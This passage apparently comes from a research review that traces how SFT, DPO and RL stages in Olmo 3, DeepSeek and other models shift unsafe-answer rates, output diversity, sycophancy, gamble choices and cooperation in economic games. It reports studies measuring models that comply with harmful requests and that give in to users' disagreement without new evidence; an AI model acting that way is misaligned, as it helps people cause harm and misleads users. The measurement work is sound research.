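Small differences in the table mean little. Latif and colleagues ran Instruct-SFT a second time with the same settings, always taking the most probable next token, and got 3.9% instead of 3.0% on SORRY-Bench and 5.4% instead of 4.8% on AILuminate. Instruct's apparent rise on SORRY-Bench between SFT and the end of training, also from 3.0% to 3.9%, could therefore be variation between runs. The rise on AILuminate, from 4.8% to 9.8%, is too large to be explained this way.

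DPO raised the rate in both branches and on both tests, possibly because Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred response in all of Think's pairs and some of Instruct's, regardless of content. Yan and colleagues had found that this model sometimes gives harmful answers to harmful requests, especially with thinking on. When it gave such an answer and the smaller model refused, DPO would have taught Olmo to comply. But the institute's own safety score, on which higher is safer, rose slightly at this stage, from 65.8 to 67.7 for Think and from 89.5 to 89.9 for Instruct, so it isn't certain that DPO made either model less safe.

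### Working out a difference-in-differences

At the end of training, Think has the higher unsafe rate, by 3.7 points on SORRY-Bench (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 6.2) and about 5.5 points on AILuminate (3.7 to 7.5). Both intervals are calculated by comparing the models' answers prompt by prompt. The finished models therefore differ, but these results don't show when the difference arose.

Difference-in-differences is a standard way to use earlier measurements in such a comparison. Suppose one of two towns introduces a policy, and unemployment was already higher there. Comparing the towns afterwards would blame the policy for the old gap. Instead, an economist takes the change in the town with the policy and subtracts the change in the town without it. Applied to the period after SFT in Olmo 3, the calculation is

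DiD = (Think final − Think-SFT) − (Instruct final − Instruct-SFT)

This gives (7.6 − 8.9) − (3.9 − 3.0) = −2.2 percentage points for SORRY-Bench and (15.3 − 13.8) − (9.8 − 4.8) = −3.5 for AILuminate. Equivalently, the gap between the branches shrank from 5.9 to 3.7 points on SORRY-Bench and from 9.0 to 5.5 on AILuminate.

The whole gap therefore existed before either branch went through DPO or RL, and if those stages changed it, they narrowed it. The narrowing is only moderately certain. If the four rates in each calculation are treated as independent, the standard error is about 2.2 points for SORRY-Bench and 1.8 for AILuminate, so the SORRY-Bench result could easily be chance and the AILuminate result is borderline. Instruct's lead in the institute's safety scores also fell, from 23.7 points after SFT to 16.9 at the end.

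Instruct-SFT began as Think-SFT, so the early 5.9-point gap is an improvement the chat branch made during its extra round of SFT, rather than a loss of refusals in Think. Part of the improvement may be a mode effect, because Instruct-SFT answers directly and Think-SFT writes a trace first.

The method removes anything that adds a constant amount to the gap. If writing a trace always raises Think's unsafe rate by two points, those points are in both the early and the late gap and cancel out. The same goes for the test's length limits of 12,000 tokens for Think and 1,024 for Instruct, which could have cut off some of Instruct's longer answers.

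The comparison still doesn't isolate RL, because both Olmo branches went through DPO and RL, whereas one of the towns in the example had no policy. The −2.2 and −3.5 points are differences between two packages of training, each with its own preference pairs, RL prompts and proportion of chat. If RL had made both branches less safe by the same amount, the result would be zero.

The method also assumes that the two branches would have changed equally under equal training, which is doubtful here. Instruct-SFT's rate on SORRY-Bench was 3.0% and could hardly improve, while Think-SFT's was 8.9% and had more room to fall. The same training could lower Think's rate but not Instruct's, and this would appear in the calculation as a difference between the two kinds of training.

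### The RL stage on its own

Olmo 3 also allows a simpler comparison, of one model just before and just after RL, which DeepSeek's missing checkpoints ruled out for R1. Between Think-DPO and the finished Think, the unsafe rate fell from 12.2% to 7.6% on SORRY-Bench and from 18.2% to 15.3% on AILuminate. The SORRY-Bench drop is a little more than twice its standard error, and the AILuminate drop is a little less than twice. As scored by SORRY-Bench's own judge, the share of requests fulfilled fell from 46.3% to 34.6%. The institute's safety score rose from 67.7 to 70.7.

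The 32B reasoning model had a longer RL run. The developers released it after 750 steps, then continued training on the same prompts to 2,300 steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. Its safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6. Ettinger and colleagues discuss the gains in mathematics, reasoning and instruction following from the extra steps, but not the safety gain, although it is among the largest. Both releases used the same SFT examples, preference pairs and RL prompts, so the additional RL likely caused the safety gain.

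These results count against the idea that reasoning RL inevitably weakens refusals. Here, a model that had learned to refuse became safer after a large amount of RL with no penalty for drifting and no safety-specific reward.

But these results don't show that rewarding correct answers makes a model safer. A fifth of Think's prompts were general chat scored by Qwen3-32B, which may have scored polite refusals highly. On another 29%, the model was rewarded for following explicit instructions. To separate the effects of these rewards, the developers would have had to repeat the run with only mathematics and code. They did something similar with the RL-Zero models, but started from the base model, which had no trained refusals to weaken.

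### What an unsafe rate means without refusal training

The RL-Zero models are Olmo's equivalent of R1-Zero. The developers trained each one from the base model with RL alone, using a different reward for each. Latif and colleagues found a very wide spread among them.

| RL-Zero model | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate | Requests fulfilled, by SORRY-Bench's own judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 10.3% | 13.9% | 18.1% |
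| Mix | 20.2% | 25.8% | 37.2% |
| Code | 25.7% | 32.8% | 47.3% |
| Math | 35.1% | 39.2% | 44.1% |
| General | 55.7% | 59.3% | 89.0% |
| Base, for comparison | 39.0% | 35.4% | 55.4% |

The instruction-following model has about the same unsafe rate as Think-SFT, which was trained on about 90,000 examples from safety datasets. It would be odd if rewarding the instruction-following model for keeping to word limits had made it equally cautious.

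A more likely explanation is that the low rate reflects poor help rather than caution. An unsafe rate is roughly the product of two shares:

unsafe rate = share of requests the model tries to fulfill × share of those attempts that give real help

Refusal training lowers the first share. A model without it may try to fulfill nearly every request, in which case its unsafe rate depends mostly on the second share, which reflects competence. The base model's unsafe rate of 39.0% fits this reading. It had no refusal training, yet 61% of its responses were harmless, probably because many of them went off topic or continued the request instead of answering it.

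The rewards could explain the spread in the same way. The General model was trained with a judge that scored the quality of its chat responses, which would tend to make it more useful to everyone, including people with harmful requests. The instruction-following model got its full reward whenever its text met the stated constraints, even if the text was useless. Training on that reward alone could produce a model that answers every request with neatly formatted text that has little content.

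This is a guess. It is also possible that the instructions and responses in the base's mid-training data included refusals, and that RL made refusals more frequent. A researcher could test this by giving the RL-Zero models harmless requests of similar difficulty. If the instruction-following model gives useless answers to those as well, its 10.3% reflects poor helpfulness. If it answers them well, it has somehow learned to treat harmful requests differently.

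The Math model is the closest to pure reasoning RL, and its unsafe rate is 3.9 points below the base's on one test and 3.8 points above it on the other. Either difference could be due to chance. The comparison is also a little unfair, because Latif and colleagues gave the base model plain text to continue but used a chat format for the RL-Zero models. Still, the results show no sign that rewarding correct mathematics made this model much more or less likely to help with harm.

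### Variety in the answers

A model's values can also change when its answers become less varied. If a base model gives many different answers to a question about religion and the finished model always gives the same one, the finished model is more settled, even if that answer was already the most common. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), Karouzos, Tan and Aletras traced this loss of variety through 13 of the 7B checkpoints. They gave each model prompts from 15 tasks, from mathematics to story writing, and sampled 16 responses to each prompt. For reasoning models, they kept only the final answer.

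The main measure uses a separate network that turns each response into a vector, so responses with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. For responses i and j with vectors e_i and e_j, the distance is 1 − cos(e_i, e_j). The diversity of a set of 16 responses is the average distance over all 120 pairs, which is zero if the responses all mean the same thing. The table shows how each stage changed the average diversity over the 15 tasks, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

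| | SFT | DPO | RL | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The SFT figure for Instruct in this table is relative to the base. Since Instruct-SFT started from Think-SFT, which had lost 62%, the second round of SFT restored some of the variety. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think-SFT lost so much because all its examples came from two teachers, QwQ-32B and R1, while Instruct-SFT learned from a broader set. That is plausible, but the two training sets also differ in their prompts and in whether they contain traces.

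RL changed the variety of answers little in either branch, and the RL-Zero models kept nearly all of the base's variety. If reasoning models give more uniform answers than base models, SFT is almost entirely the cause in this family. The small changes from RL went in opposite directions, with variety rising in Think and falling in Instruct. Karouzos and colleagues describe the RL stage as the same in both branches and attribute the difference to the state of each model before RL, with Think already so uniform that its variety could only rise. But Instruct's RL prompts were different and included a larger share of chat, which could also explain the difference.

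Some of the loss of diversity is an improvement, because a model's answers become more alike when it stops making mistakes in mathematics. Karouzos and colleagues separated out this effect on tasks with checkable answers by measuring diversity among correct responses only. With this measure, 38% of the loss remained on a programming test and 83% on an instruction-following test.

Questions of value have no answer key, so the same separation isn't possible for them. Think also lost the most diversity on these questions. On PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested topics, its diversity fell by 78%, compared with the average of 62%. This may mean that Think expresses fewer views, but the measure also responds to wording and subject matter. Two short essays that reach opposite conclusions about abortion can have similar vectors.

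A second measure suggests that some disagreement survived in Think. Karouzos and colleagues used a classifier to judge whether pairs of responses contradict each other. On PRISM, Think's responses still contradicted each other more often than they agreed, while Instruct's no longer did. Instruct seems to have converged on a position as well as a style. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether Think's contradictions reflect a real range of views or incoherence.

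### Suppressing Think's reasoning

The narrowing in Think could have come from reasoning before each answer, since a model that does this might keep reaching the same answer. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by starting each reply with an empty pair of reasoning tags, which made the three Think checkpoints answer directly. Diversity didn't recover at any stage. The largest increases were 0.025 on a test of following instructions, where the gap between the base and Think was 0.153, and 0.046 in story writing. They conclude that the narrowing is in the weights.

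Unlike Qwen3, Think never learned in post-training to answer after an empty trace. Its SFT examples contained full traces, its preference pairs came from Qwen models with thinking on, and its responses in RL averaged more than 10,000 tokens. With this unfamiliar input, Think's accuracy fell by 18% on grade-school mathematics and 32% on harder geometry problems, and its score on a test of complex everyday requests fell from 4.6 to 1.4.

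The intervention damaged the model so much that an increase in diversity would have been ambiguous, because the model might have regained its range or merely become confused. In mathematics, for example, the answers without a trace contradicted each other more because more of them were wrong. But diversity didn't recover, and since confusion would usually add variety, this is fairly good evidence that the trace wasn't what kept the answers alike. The evidence would be weaker if the damaged model tended to fall back on a few stock answers.

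### Giving in to the user

In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tracked another tendency, sycophancy, through the training stages. Sycophancy here means changing an answer to suit the user when the user offers no new evidence. They tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of models, including all the branches of Olmo 3.

Each trial begins with a short moral account. In one, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend who is deathly allergic to nuts. The researchers write the assistant's first verdict themselves, "wrong" in some trials and "acceptable" in others, so that every checkpoint has the same position to defend. The user then disagrees, or makes a neutral remark, and asks for the verdict again. The score is

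capitulation = chance of switching after disagreement − chance of switching after the neutral remark

The subtraction is necessary because models often change a verdict for no reason. Near the end of its first stage of pretraining, Olmo 3 7B did so 46% of the time.

The tendency to capitulate appeared before any post-training. Capitulation rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within the first 2,000 steps of mid-training, when instruction data entered the mix, and the finished base model scored 0.54. Post-training lowered the score in Instruct and raised it in Think, by at most 0.15 in either case.

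This pattern doesn't hold across tests and model sizes, so it doesn't show that reasoning training makes models more sycophantic. When Huang and Cai replaced the moral accounts with factual claims, the 7B Instruct and Think models both gave in more than the base (0.39 for the base, 0.50 for Instruct and 0.68 for Think). At 32B, both gave in slightly less than the base (0.35 for the base, 0.29 for Instruct and 0.33 for Think).

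The Think scores were also measured with reasoning off, although people normally use Think with it on. Huang and Cai read the verdict directly from the model's next-word probabilities, without a reasoning trace, and used an empty trace when they sampled full replies from Think. Keeping the mode fixed brings the comparison closer to isolating the effect of the weights. For factual claims, the effects in Think's sampled replies correlated only 0.52 with the effects in the probabilities, compared with 0.92 for Instruct.

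Huang and Cai also examined which questions a model gives in on, since two models with the same average may give in on quite different questions. They tried to predict the finished model's pattern from earlier checkpoints, after accounting for how easily each checkpoint changes its verdict without pressure. A score of 1 means the earlier checkpoint predicts the rest of the pattern perfectly, and 0 means it doesn't help predict it.

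| Finished 7B model | Predicted from the base | From its own SFT checkpoint | From its own DPO checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Instruct | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.92 |

The pattern comes almost entirely from SFT and DPO, not the base, and RL barely changes it. The finished Think and Instruct models' patterns also predict each other poorly, at 0.10 or below, so two models can share a base, and even Think-SFT, without having the same weak points.

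The RL-Zero models, which skipped SFT and DPO, can keep much more of the base's pattern, depending on the reward. The base predicts the Math model's pattern at 0.94, the Code model's at 0.91 and the General model's at 0.81, but the instruction-following model's at only 0.33. The scores are lower when the prompts use the chat format, though Math still has the highest and instruction following the lowest. The Math model also stayed close to the base on harmful requests.

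The older Olmo 2 32B is an exception to the rule that RL changes little, since it acquired most of its final pattern during RL. Olmo 3's stability during RL may therefore depend on what SFT and DPO had already established.

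## Choices under risk and in games, 2025 and 2026

Researchers can more easily tell a changed preference from better arithmetic when choices involve money, because they can calculate what each option is worth. For gambles, the evidence favors better arithmetic. It is less clear why some reasoning models give less to other players in games.

### Three pairs of gambles

Ge and colleagues tested 20 models on three pairs of gambles.

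| Pair | Option A | Option B | Expected payoff of A | Expected payoff of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 with probability 33% | 96 with probability 34% | 33 | 32.64 |
| 2 | 5,000 with probability 80% | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 | 3,500 |
| 3 | 7 with probability 10% | 4 with probability 20% | 0.70 | 0.80 |

In a second version of each pair, the amounts were losses. The researchers also varied the order of the options, the kind of explanation they asked for, and whether the model saw the probabilities or only a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. This made 324 questions, and each model answered every question ten times. The 360 human participants chose from the same pairs.

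For each question, the researchers recorded how often a model picked a given option, then correlated these rates with the choices of an imaginary agent that always takes the higher expected payoff. The reasoning models GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 correlated with this agent at 0.86 to 1. The chat models GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-Chat and Claude Haiku 4.5 all correlated with it below 0.5, and people correlated at 0.14. None of the chat models correlated with the human choices above 0.42.

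A model's choices can correlate poorly with the payoff maximizer's for reasons other than its attitude to risk. For example, a model that always picks the option listed first would have a correlation of zero, whatever the gambles. Both the order of the options and the switch from gains to losses strongly affected the chat models, while order had almost no effect on the reasoning models. People behaved more like the reasoning models in both respects.

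DeepSeek's two models fall into different groups, but they may not be the original V3 and R1. The study doesn't specify the version of DeepSeek-Chat, and it includes GPT-5.1, which came out in November 2025, three months after V3.1 replaced V3.

### One gamble with two explanations

Ge and colleagues also fitted a formula from prospect theory, a standard account of how people weigh risks. The formula gives an amount x a subjective value of x^σ. If σ is below 1, each additional dollar counts for less than the one before, which favors safe options. If σ is 1, only the expected payoff matters, and if it is above 1, the formula favors long shots.

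In the second pair, if σ is 0.5, the 5,000 is worth 70.7 and the sure 3,500 is worth 59.2. The gamble is worth 0.8 × 70.7 = 56.6, so the formula predicts that the model takes the sure amount. If σ is 1, the gamble is worth 4,000 and the model takes it. If a chat model takes the sure amount and the reasoning model from the same base gambles, the formula can describe the difference as a rise in σ from 0.5 to 1, meaning that training removed the model's caution. But the choices would be the same if the chat model had picked the safer-sounding option without calculating and the reasoning model had multiplied 0.8 by 5,000.

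A model that calculates expected values takes a sure loss of 3,500 over a gamble with an expected loss of 4,000. Someone who saw only those answers would conclude that reasoning training had made the model more cautious.

The formula has three more parameters. One, γ, describes how far the model distorts probabilities, with no distortion at γ = 1. The other two measure decisiveness for gains and for losses, which is how reliably the model picks the option with the higher value under the formula. Prospect theory usually has a parameter for loss aversion, the extra weight that people put on losses. When every outcome is a loss or zero, that weight multiplies both options equally and the fit can't distinguish it from decisiveness, so the researchers left it out of their main version. These are the fitted values for questions that stated the probabilities, with decisiveness capped at 1,000.

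| Model | σ | γ | Decisiveness, gains | Decisiveness, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.86 | 0.82 | 181 | 149 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 832 | 711 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.84 | 0.75 | 57 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.85 | 0.82 | 1,000 | 403 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 0.94 | 0.85 | 56 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 0.87 | 0.81 | 726 | 1,000 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 0.88 | 0.81 | 215 | 121 |
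| Olmo 3 7B Think | 1.33 | 1.16 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

DeepSeek's two models have the same σ and almost the same γ, so by this measure they treat risk almost identically, but R1 is much more consistent. The two Qwen pairs show a similar pattern, with small differences in σ and very large ones in decisiveness. Better calculation would produce this pattern, because frequent arithmetic errors make a model look indecisive.

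Olmo 3 Think's σ of 1.33 would suggest a preference for long shots, but three pairs of gambles are too few to determine σ. If a model doesn't distort probabilities, any σ between about 0.73 and 1.24 predicts that it will choose the gamble with the higher expected payoff in all three pairs. Allowing γ to vary widens that range. GPT-5.1's fitted values (σ = 0.87, γ = 0.81) and Olmo 3 Think's predict the same payoff-maximizing choices in every pair, although GPT-5.1's σ suggests caution and Olmo 3 Think's suggests risk-seeking. The published 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.1's σ, 1.28 to 1.35, doesn't contain the estimate of 0.87.

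### The open pairs and Olmo 3 by stage

Ge and colleagues attribute the divide to training for mathematical reasoning, because the model with that training is closer to the payoff maximizer in all three open pairs. But the pairs aren't equally well matched. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had extra pretraining on mathematical text, so it doesn't share its immediate base with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The appendix lists the 30B pair under Qwen2.5 instead of Qwen3, so it's hard to know exactly which weights the study used. Only the Olmo 3 pair has a fully documented common origin.

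When the questions stated the probabilities, Olmo 3 chose like a payoff maximizer even before reasoning RL. Its Think-SFT checkpoint, which had learned only by imitation, had a decisiveness of 1,000 for gains and 509 for losses. DPO and RL changed little. The researchers didn't test the Olmo base, so we can't tell how much of this behavior SFT added.

They suggest that the initial SFT stage is the main source of the split between reasoning and chat models. But Instruct-SFT started from Think-SFT, so it went through the same stage. Its decisiveness is only 309 for gains and 130 for losses, which means the chat branch moved away from payoff maximizing when it learned to answer directly. The Instruct model may still be able to do the sums if it has room to write them out. If so, the split comes largely from whether the model writes out its reasoning before answering.

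On the history questions, which showed the model only past payoffs, the 7B Think model's decisiveness for gains rose from 22 after SFT to 1,000 after DPO. Ge and colleagues report no systematic effect of DPO or RL, but preference tuning seems to have mattered a good deal here. Most of the open reasoning models also behaved much less like the payoff maximizer when given histories. Harder arithmetic explains that drop better than a preference that depends on how the question is presented.

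### Length limits and discarded answers

The experiment limited every response to 1,024 tokens, and the researchers left responses without a valid choice out of the choice rates. Reasoning models write much longer responses, so they are more likely to hit this limit. If most of the discarded responses were ones where the model had switched between options at length, the remaining ones would make it look more decisive than it is.

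The study doesn't report how many answers each model lost. Its confidence intervals assume about 20 valid answers per condition. If a condition combines the two orders of the options, 20 is the maximum, so few answers were lost overall, although one or two models could still have lost many. The limit is a bigger concern for lists of 100 payoffs than for one multiplication per option, so it probably didn't change the main result for stated probabilities.

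The prompt also put the chat models at a disadvantage because it required the letter A or B before the explanation, even when the explanation was supposed to be mathematical. A chat model that followed this order had to choose before it could calculate, while a reasoning model could calculate in its trace. Chat models often matched the payoff maximizer less closely when asked for a mathematical explanation than when asked for one sentence. Most of them probably didn't calculate before choosing, so this doesn't show that they would choose badly if they did.

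### Giving and cooperating

In games with other players, calculating the payoffs doesn't settle what to do, because a player can also care about what the others get. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared chat and reasoning models from four developers on six such games, with 100 trials of each. Three of the games measured cooperation:

- In the dictator game, the model has 100 points and decides how many to give to a partner who has none.
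- In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each keep their 100 points or give them to the other, who receives double.
- In the public goods game, four players each keep 100 points or put them into a pool, which doubles and is split equally. Someone who contributes 100 gets back only 50 of it.

| Chat model → reasoning model | Share given in the dictator game | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in the public goods game |
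|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 49.6% → 42.0% | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47.3% → 29.7% | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 48.8% → 27.6% | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 41.0% → 32.1% | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

Li and Shirado conclude that reasoning makes models put individual gain ahead of the group. They assume from the release dates that the models in each row share a foundation. The shared foundation is documented for DeepSeek, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a single model with two modes. OpenAI and Google haven't published enough to check the other two rows, which contain by far the largest drops.

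In the DeepSeek pair, V3 hardly cooperated to begin with. The difference in the prisoner's dilemma is three trials in 100 and could be chance. The falls in the other two games are real, but they may come from any difference in how DeepSeek trained the two models. With Claude, turning thinking on lowered cooperation by only 4 to 6 points and giving by 9.

Greed also poorly describes R1's behavior in the three games about punishment. In one, the model could give up 6 points to take 30 from a player who had stolen from someone else. A selfish player would never do this, but R1 did in all 100 trials and V3 in 95. In the ultimatum game, a partner offers a share of 100 points, and both players get nothing if the model refuses. A selfish player would accept almost any offer. The lowest offer R1 would accept averaged 21.9 points, compared with 10 for V3. R1 punished less often than V3 only in the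 third game, where the model's own partner had let it down (79 trials compared with 90).

In the same study, GPT-4o's cooperation fell without any change in its weights. It cooperated in 96% of public goods trials when it answered directly and in 33% when it first worked through 15 steps. But the steps, which GPT-4o generated itself, weren't neutral. In a published example, the final step includes ensuring self-interest.

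### Repeated games

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every copy got 20 tokens and chose between a group whose members could reward or punish each other and one whose members could not. The game increased each group's contributions by 60% and split them equally among its members. If all seven joined one group, each token contributed returned about 0.23 tokens to the copy that gave it, but every copy ended up better off if all contributed than if none did.

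DeepSeek-V3 contributed 14.3 tokens on average and Llama 3.3 contributed 18.7, compared with 5.4 for OpenAI's o1-mini. The experiment didn't include R1, so it has no documented pair of chat and reasoning models from the same base. The closest to a controlled comparison is OpenAI's o3-mini at three levels of reasoning effort. Contrary to the paper's title, its contributions rose with effort, from 9.3 tokens at low to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, although the high-effort figure comes from a single run.

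R1 does cooperate in some repeated games. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, most lasting ten rounds, and R1 cooperated at a steady, middling rate throughout. The options were named with random letters, and models could see the previous rounds. Defecting always earns more points in a single prisoner's dilemma, but over ten rounds cooperating can earn more if the opponent cooperates too. A model good at working out its payoffs could therefore refuse to cooperate in a single round and still cooperate over ten.

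Affonso also tested two models with thinking on and off. Cooperation was 39.3% and 39.8% in the two settings for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 28.5% without thinking and 26.5% with it for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The effect of thinking was close to zero, perhaps because the models could write out some reasoning in their visible answers even with thinking off. Across all 25 models, cooperation ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%, so developer and model generation mattered far more than the thinking setting.

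### Recognizing a textbook game

A reasoning model might also give less because it recognizes the game and recalls how textbooks treat it. R1's behavior in the one-shot games fits this rather well. In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, where the textbook solution is to keep the points, R1 always kept them. In the dictator game, people in experiments give away 28% on average, according to a published figure used in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026). R1 gave an average of 27.6%, and its gifts varied so little that nearly all must have been between about 20 and 35 points. This looks more like recalling a typical result than weighing up how much to share, though the match could be a coincidence.

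Other models give explicit textbook reasons. In the public goods experiment, the group that increasingly defected, typified by o1-mini, cited the Nash equilibrium 32 percentage points more often than the cooperative group. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Citing it is weak evidence that a model is recalling textbook material, because a model that had worked out the payoffs itself might use the same term.

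Changing the payoffs is a better check because it makes the memorized answer wrong. Bin Tareaf did this with the ultimatum game by giving the responder 40 points for refusing, so that it should refuse any lower offer. The only reasoning model of the twelve, a small distilled version of R1, rejected offers of 10 to 37 points in more than 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 and above. No other model had the right threshold. Qwen3-32B refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which suggests that it had memorized the human habit of rejecting less than about a third. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points when refusing would have earned it 40. It wasn't responding to the payoffs, so its acceptance shouldn't be read as generosity.

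*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) reports a similar result for a harmony game, in which cooperating is best for both the player and the partner. The reasoning models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI cooperated every time, unlike the chat models. So reasoning models don't defect automatically, at least in this game. But selfish and generous players would both cooperate here, so the result doesn't show how much weight a model puts on its partner's payoff.

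The chat models may be cooperating in response to the wording of the prompt. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), the larger models cooperated in nearly every trial when the options were named Cooperate and Defect. Renaming them Circle and Square produced a mixture of choices. Li and Shirado called their options A and B, so those names can't explain GPT-4o's 95%, but the order of the options might have contributed. Bin Tareaf found that listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 points. Asking Qwen3-8B to reason step by step lowered its cooperation by 99 points, without any change in the weights.

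### Separating preference from calculation

The simplest test for gambles is to state the expected payoffs in the question. For the second pair, the question would say that the gamble is worth 4,000 on average and the sure amount 3,500. If the chat model then makes the same choice as the reasoning model, it had lacked only the arithmetic. If it still takes the sure 3,500 whichever option is listed first, the two models differ in their attitude to risk. Stating the averages might suggest that they are the right basis for choosing, so the question should also give another fact about each option, such as its worst outcome.

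Gambles with equal expected payoffs would be even more informative. A model that only maximizes expected payoff has no reason to prefer either 50 points for certain or a 50% chance of 100 points. A model that reliably takes the sure amount, whatever the order and wording of the options, shows some caution that better arithmetic can't explain.

Renaming a familiar game doesn't reliably stop models from recognizing it. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) disguised games such as tic-tac-toe and found that models often identified them from the rules alone. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models reason about the repeated prisoner's dilemma instead of just remembering it. Its evidence is that they play in different styles, though they have presumably read the same literature. But their styles could also differ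 because they remember different parts of that literature.

Choices with no famous solution and no arithmetic would be better. For instance, a model could choose between 60 points for itself and 40 for a stranger, or 50 for itself and 90 for the stranger. If a reasoning model takes the selfish option more often than its chat counterpart over many such choices with random amounts, it probably gives less weight to the stranger's payoff. Running the same choices on Olmo 3's Think-DPO and the finished Think, both with their traces, would show whether the RL stage changed that weight.

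## Experiments that vary the training on purpose, October 2025 to December 2026

If V3 and R1 refuse different requests, the cause could be their SFT examples, the order of their training stages, the text each learned from the other, R1's safety stage, or reasoning RL. Comparing the released models doesn't settle which, but researchers who do the training themselves can change one factor and keep the rest the same. Most have used small models and short runs, which can show that a factor can change a model's values, but not that it did so in DeepSeek's models.

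### Changing the examples a model imitates

Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned four base models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen3, each with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They used two public datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and a chat model, and Alpaca contains synthetic tasks for teaching a model to follow instructions. Neither dataset was designed to teach opinions.

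The models learned opinions from both datasets anyway, taking on the stance that was most common in the text they imitated. WildChat raised neutral stances on immigration by 38 points in the 3B Llama model, and nearly all of that rise came in the first 9% of training. Alpaca instead raised the same model's support for immigration by 15 points. When the researchers classified the examples that touched on their test topics, 72% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive.

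Bhatia and colleagues then applied three kinds of preference training to the fine-tuned models: DPO, PPO with a learned reward model, and SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. They report little or no change in values after training on two widely used sets of preference pairs. They attribute this to a small "value gap" between the preferred and rejected responses, which usually differ in style or length but take much the same position.

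To test that explanation, they had a Qwen model write two responses to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it, and trained on these pairs instead. The table shows how many percentage points the probability of supporting immigration moved. The middle column is for UltraFeedback, one of the two ordinary sets.

| Method | Ordinary pairs | Opposed pairs, with the supportive response preferred |
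|---|---|---|
| PPO | +11 | 0 |
| DPO | +2 | +53 |
| SimPO | +18 | +15 |

Only the DPO results fit the value-gap explanation. PPO and SimPO moved the model no further with the opposed pairs than with the ordinary ones, although the two columns may not describe the same starting model. Some of the changes from ordinary pairs were also too large to call "minimal". On climate change, PPO raised support by 20 points and SimPO by 27, which is more than Alpaca's effect on immigration. The evidence that SFT sets a model's values is strong, but the claim that ordinary preference tuning leaves them unchanged holds better for DPO than for PPO or SimPO.

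Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's stability with the opposed pairs to the KL penalty, which tied the model to its SFT checkpoint. A weaker penalty allowed more drift, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning can't change opinions. R1-Zero's penalty was very weak and its reference model kept changing, and Olmo 3's developers dropped the penalty altogether, so we can't infer from PPO's stability here that those models were stable too.

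### Mixing two groups' opinions in known proportions

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the opinions in the training data more tightly. They took multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys and kept those on which two groups had different majority answers. For example, 200 questions divided Democrats from Republicans, and others divided people by education or religion. A language model paraphrased the questions to enlarge the training set. The researchers then built eleven versions of each set, varying the share of examples with one group's answers from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%.

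They trained three base models, from the Llama, Qwen and Olmo families, along five paths. Every path began with SFT. One ended there, one added DPO, one added GRPO, and two added both in opposite orders. Stages before the last normally used an even mixture, so differences between mixtures came from the final stage.

The score for a trained model counts only answers that match one of the two majorities:

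agreement with group 1 = matches with group 1 / (matches with group 1 + matches with group 2)

Suppose a model gives the Democratic answer to 120 questions, the Republican answer to 60 and some other answer to 20. Its agreement with Democrats is 120/180, or 67%. If 60% of its training examples had the Democratic answer, training has amplified the imbalance by 7 points.

All five paths amplified the imbalance on reworded versions of questions in the training set. On questions the training set hadn't covered, the models still leaned toward the majority in their data, but less strongly. The path mattered more than the model or the topic. Amplification was weaker in the two paths that ended in GRPO than in the other three, and weakest when DPO came before GRPO.

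A likely reason is that GRPO provides little training signal once a model gives the same answer nearly every time. DPO doesn't depend on what the model currently samples, so it can keep making the preferred answer more likely.

Liu and colleagues also had models reason before answering, and the models' agreement scores stayed close to the proportions in the training data, with little amplification. This looks like an effect of the reasoning itself, but GPT-5.4 wrote reasoning chains for that part of the experiment, so the training data may have differed too.

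These experiments used GRPO to reward a model for choosing a particular group's answer, whereas R1-Zero's training rewarded it for solving problems. The result shows how strongly GRPO teaches an opinion when it rewards that opinion directly, but it doesn't show whether rewarding mathematics changes opinions as a side effect.

### Removing a preference, and how firmly it holds

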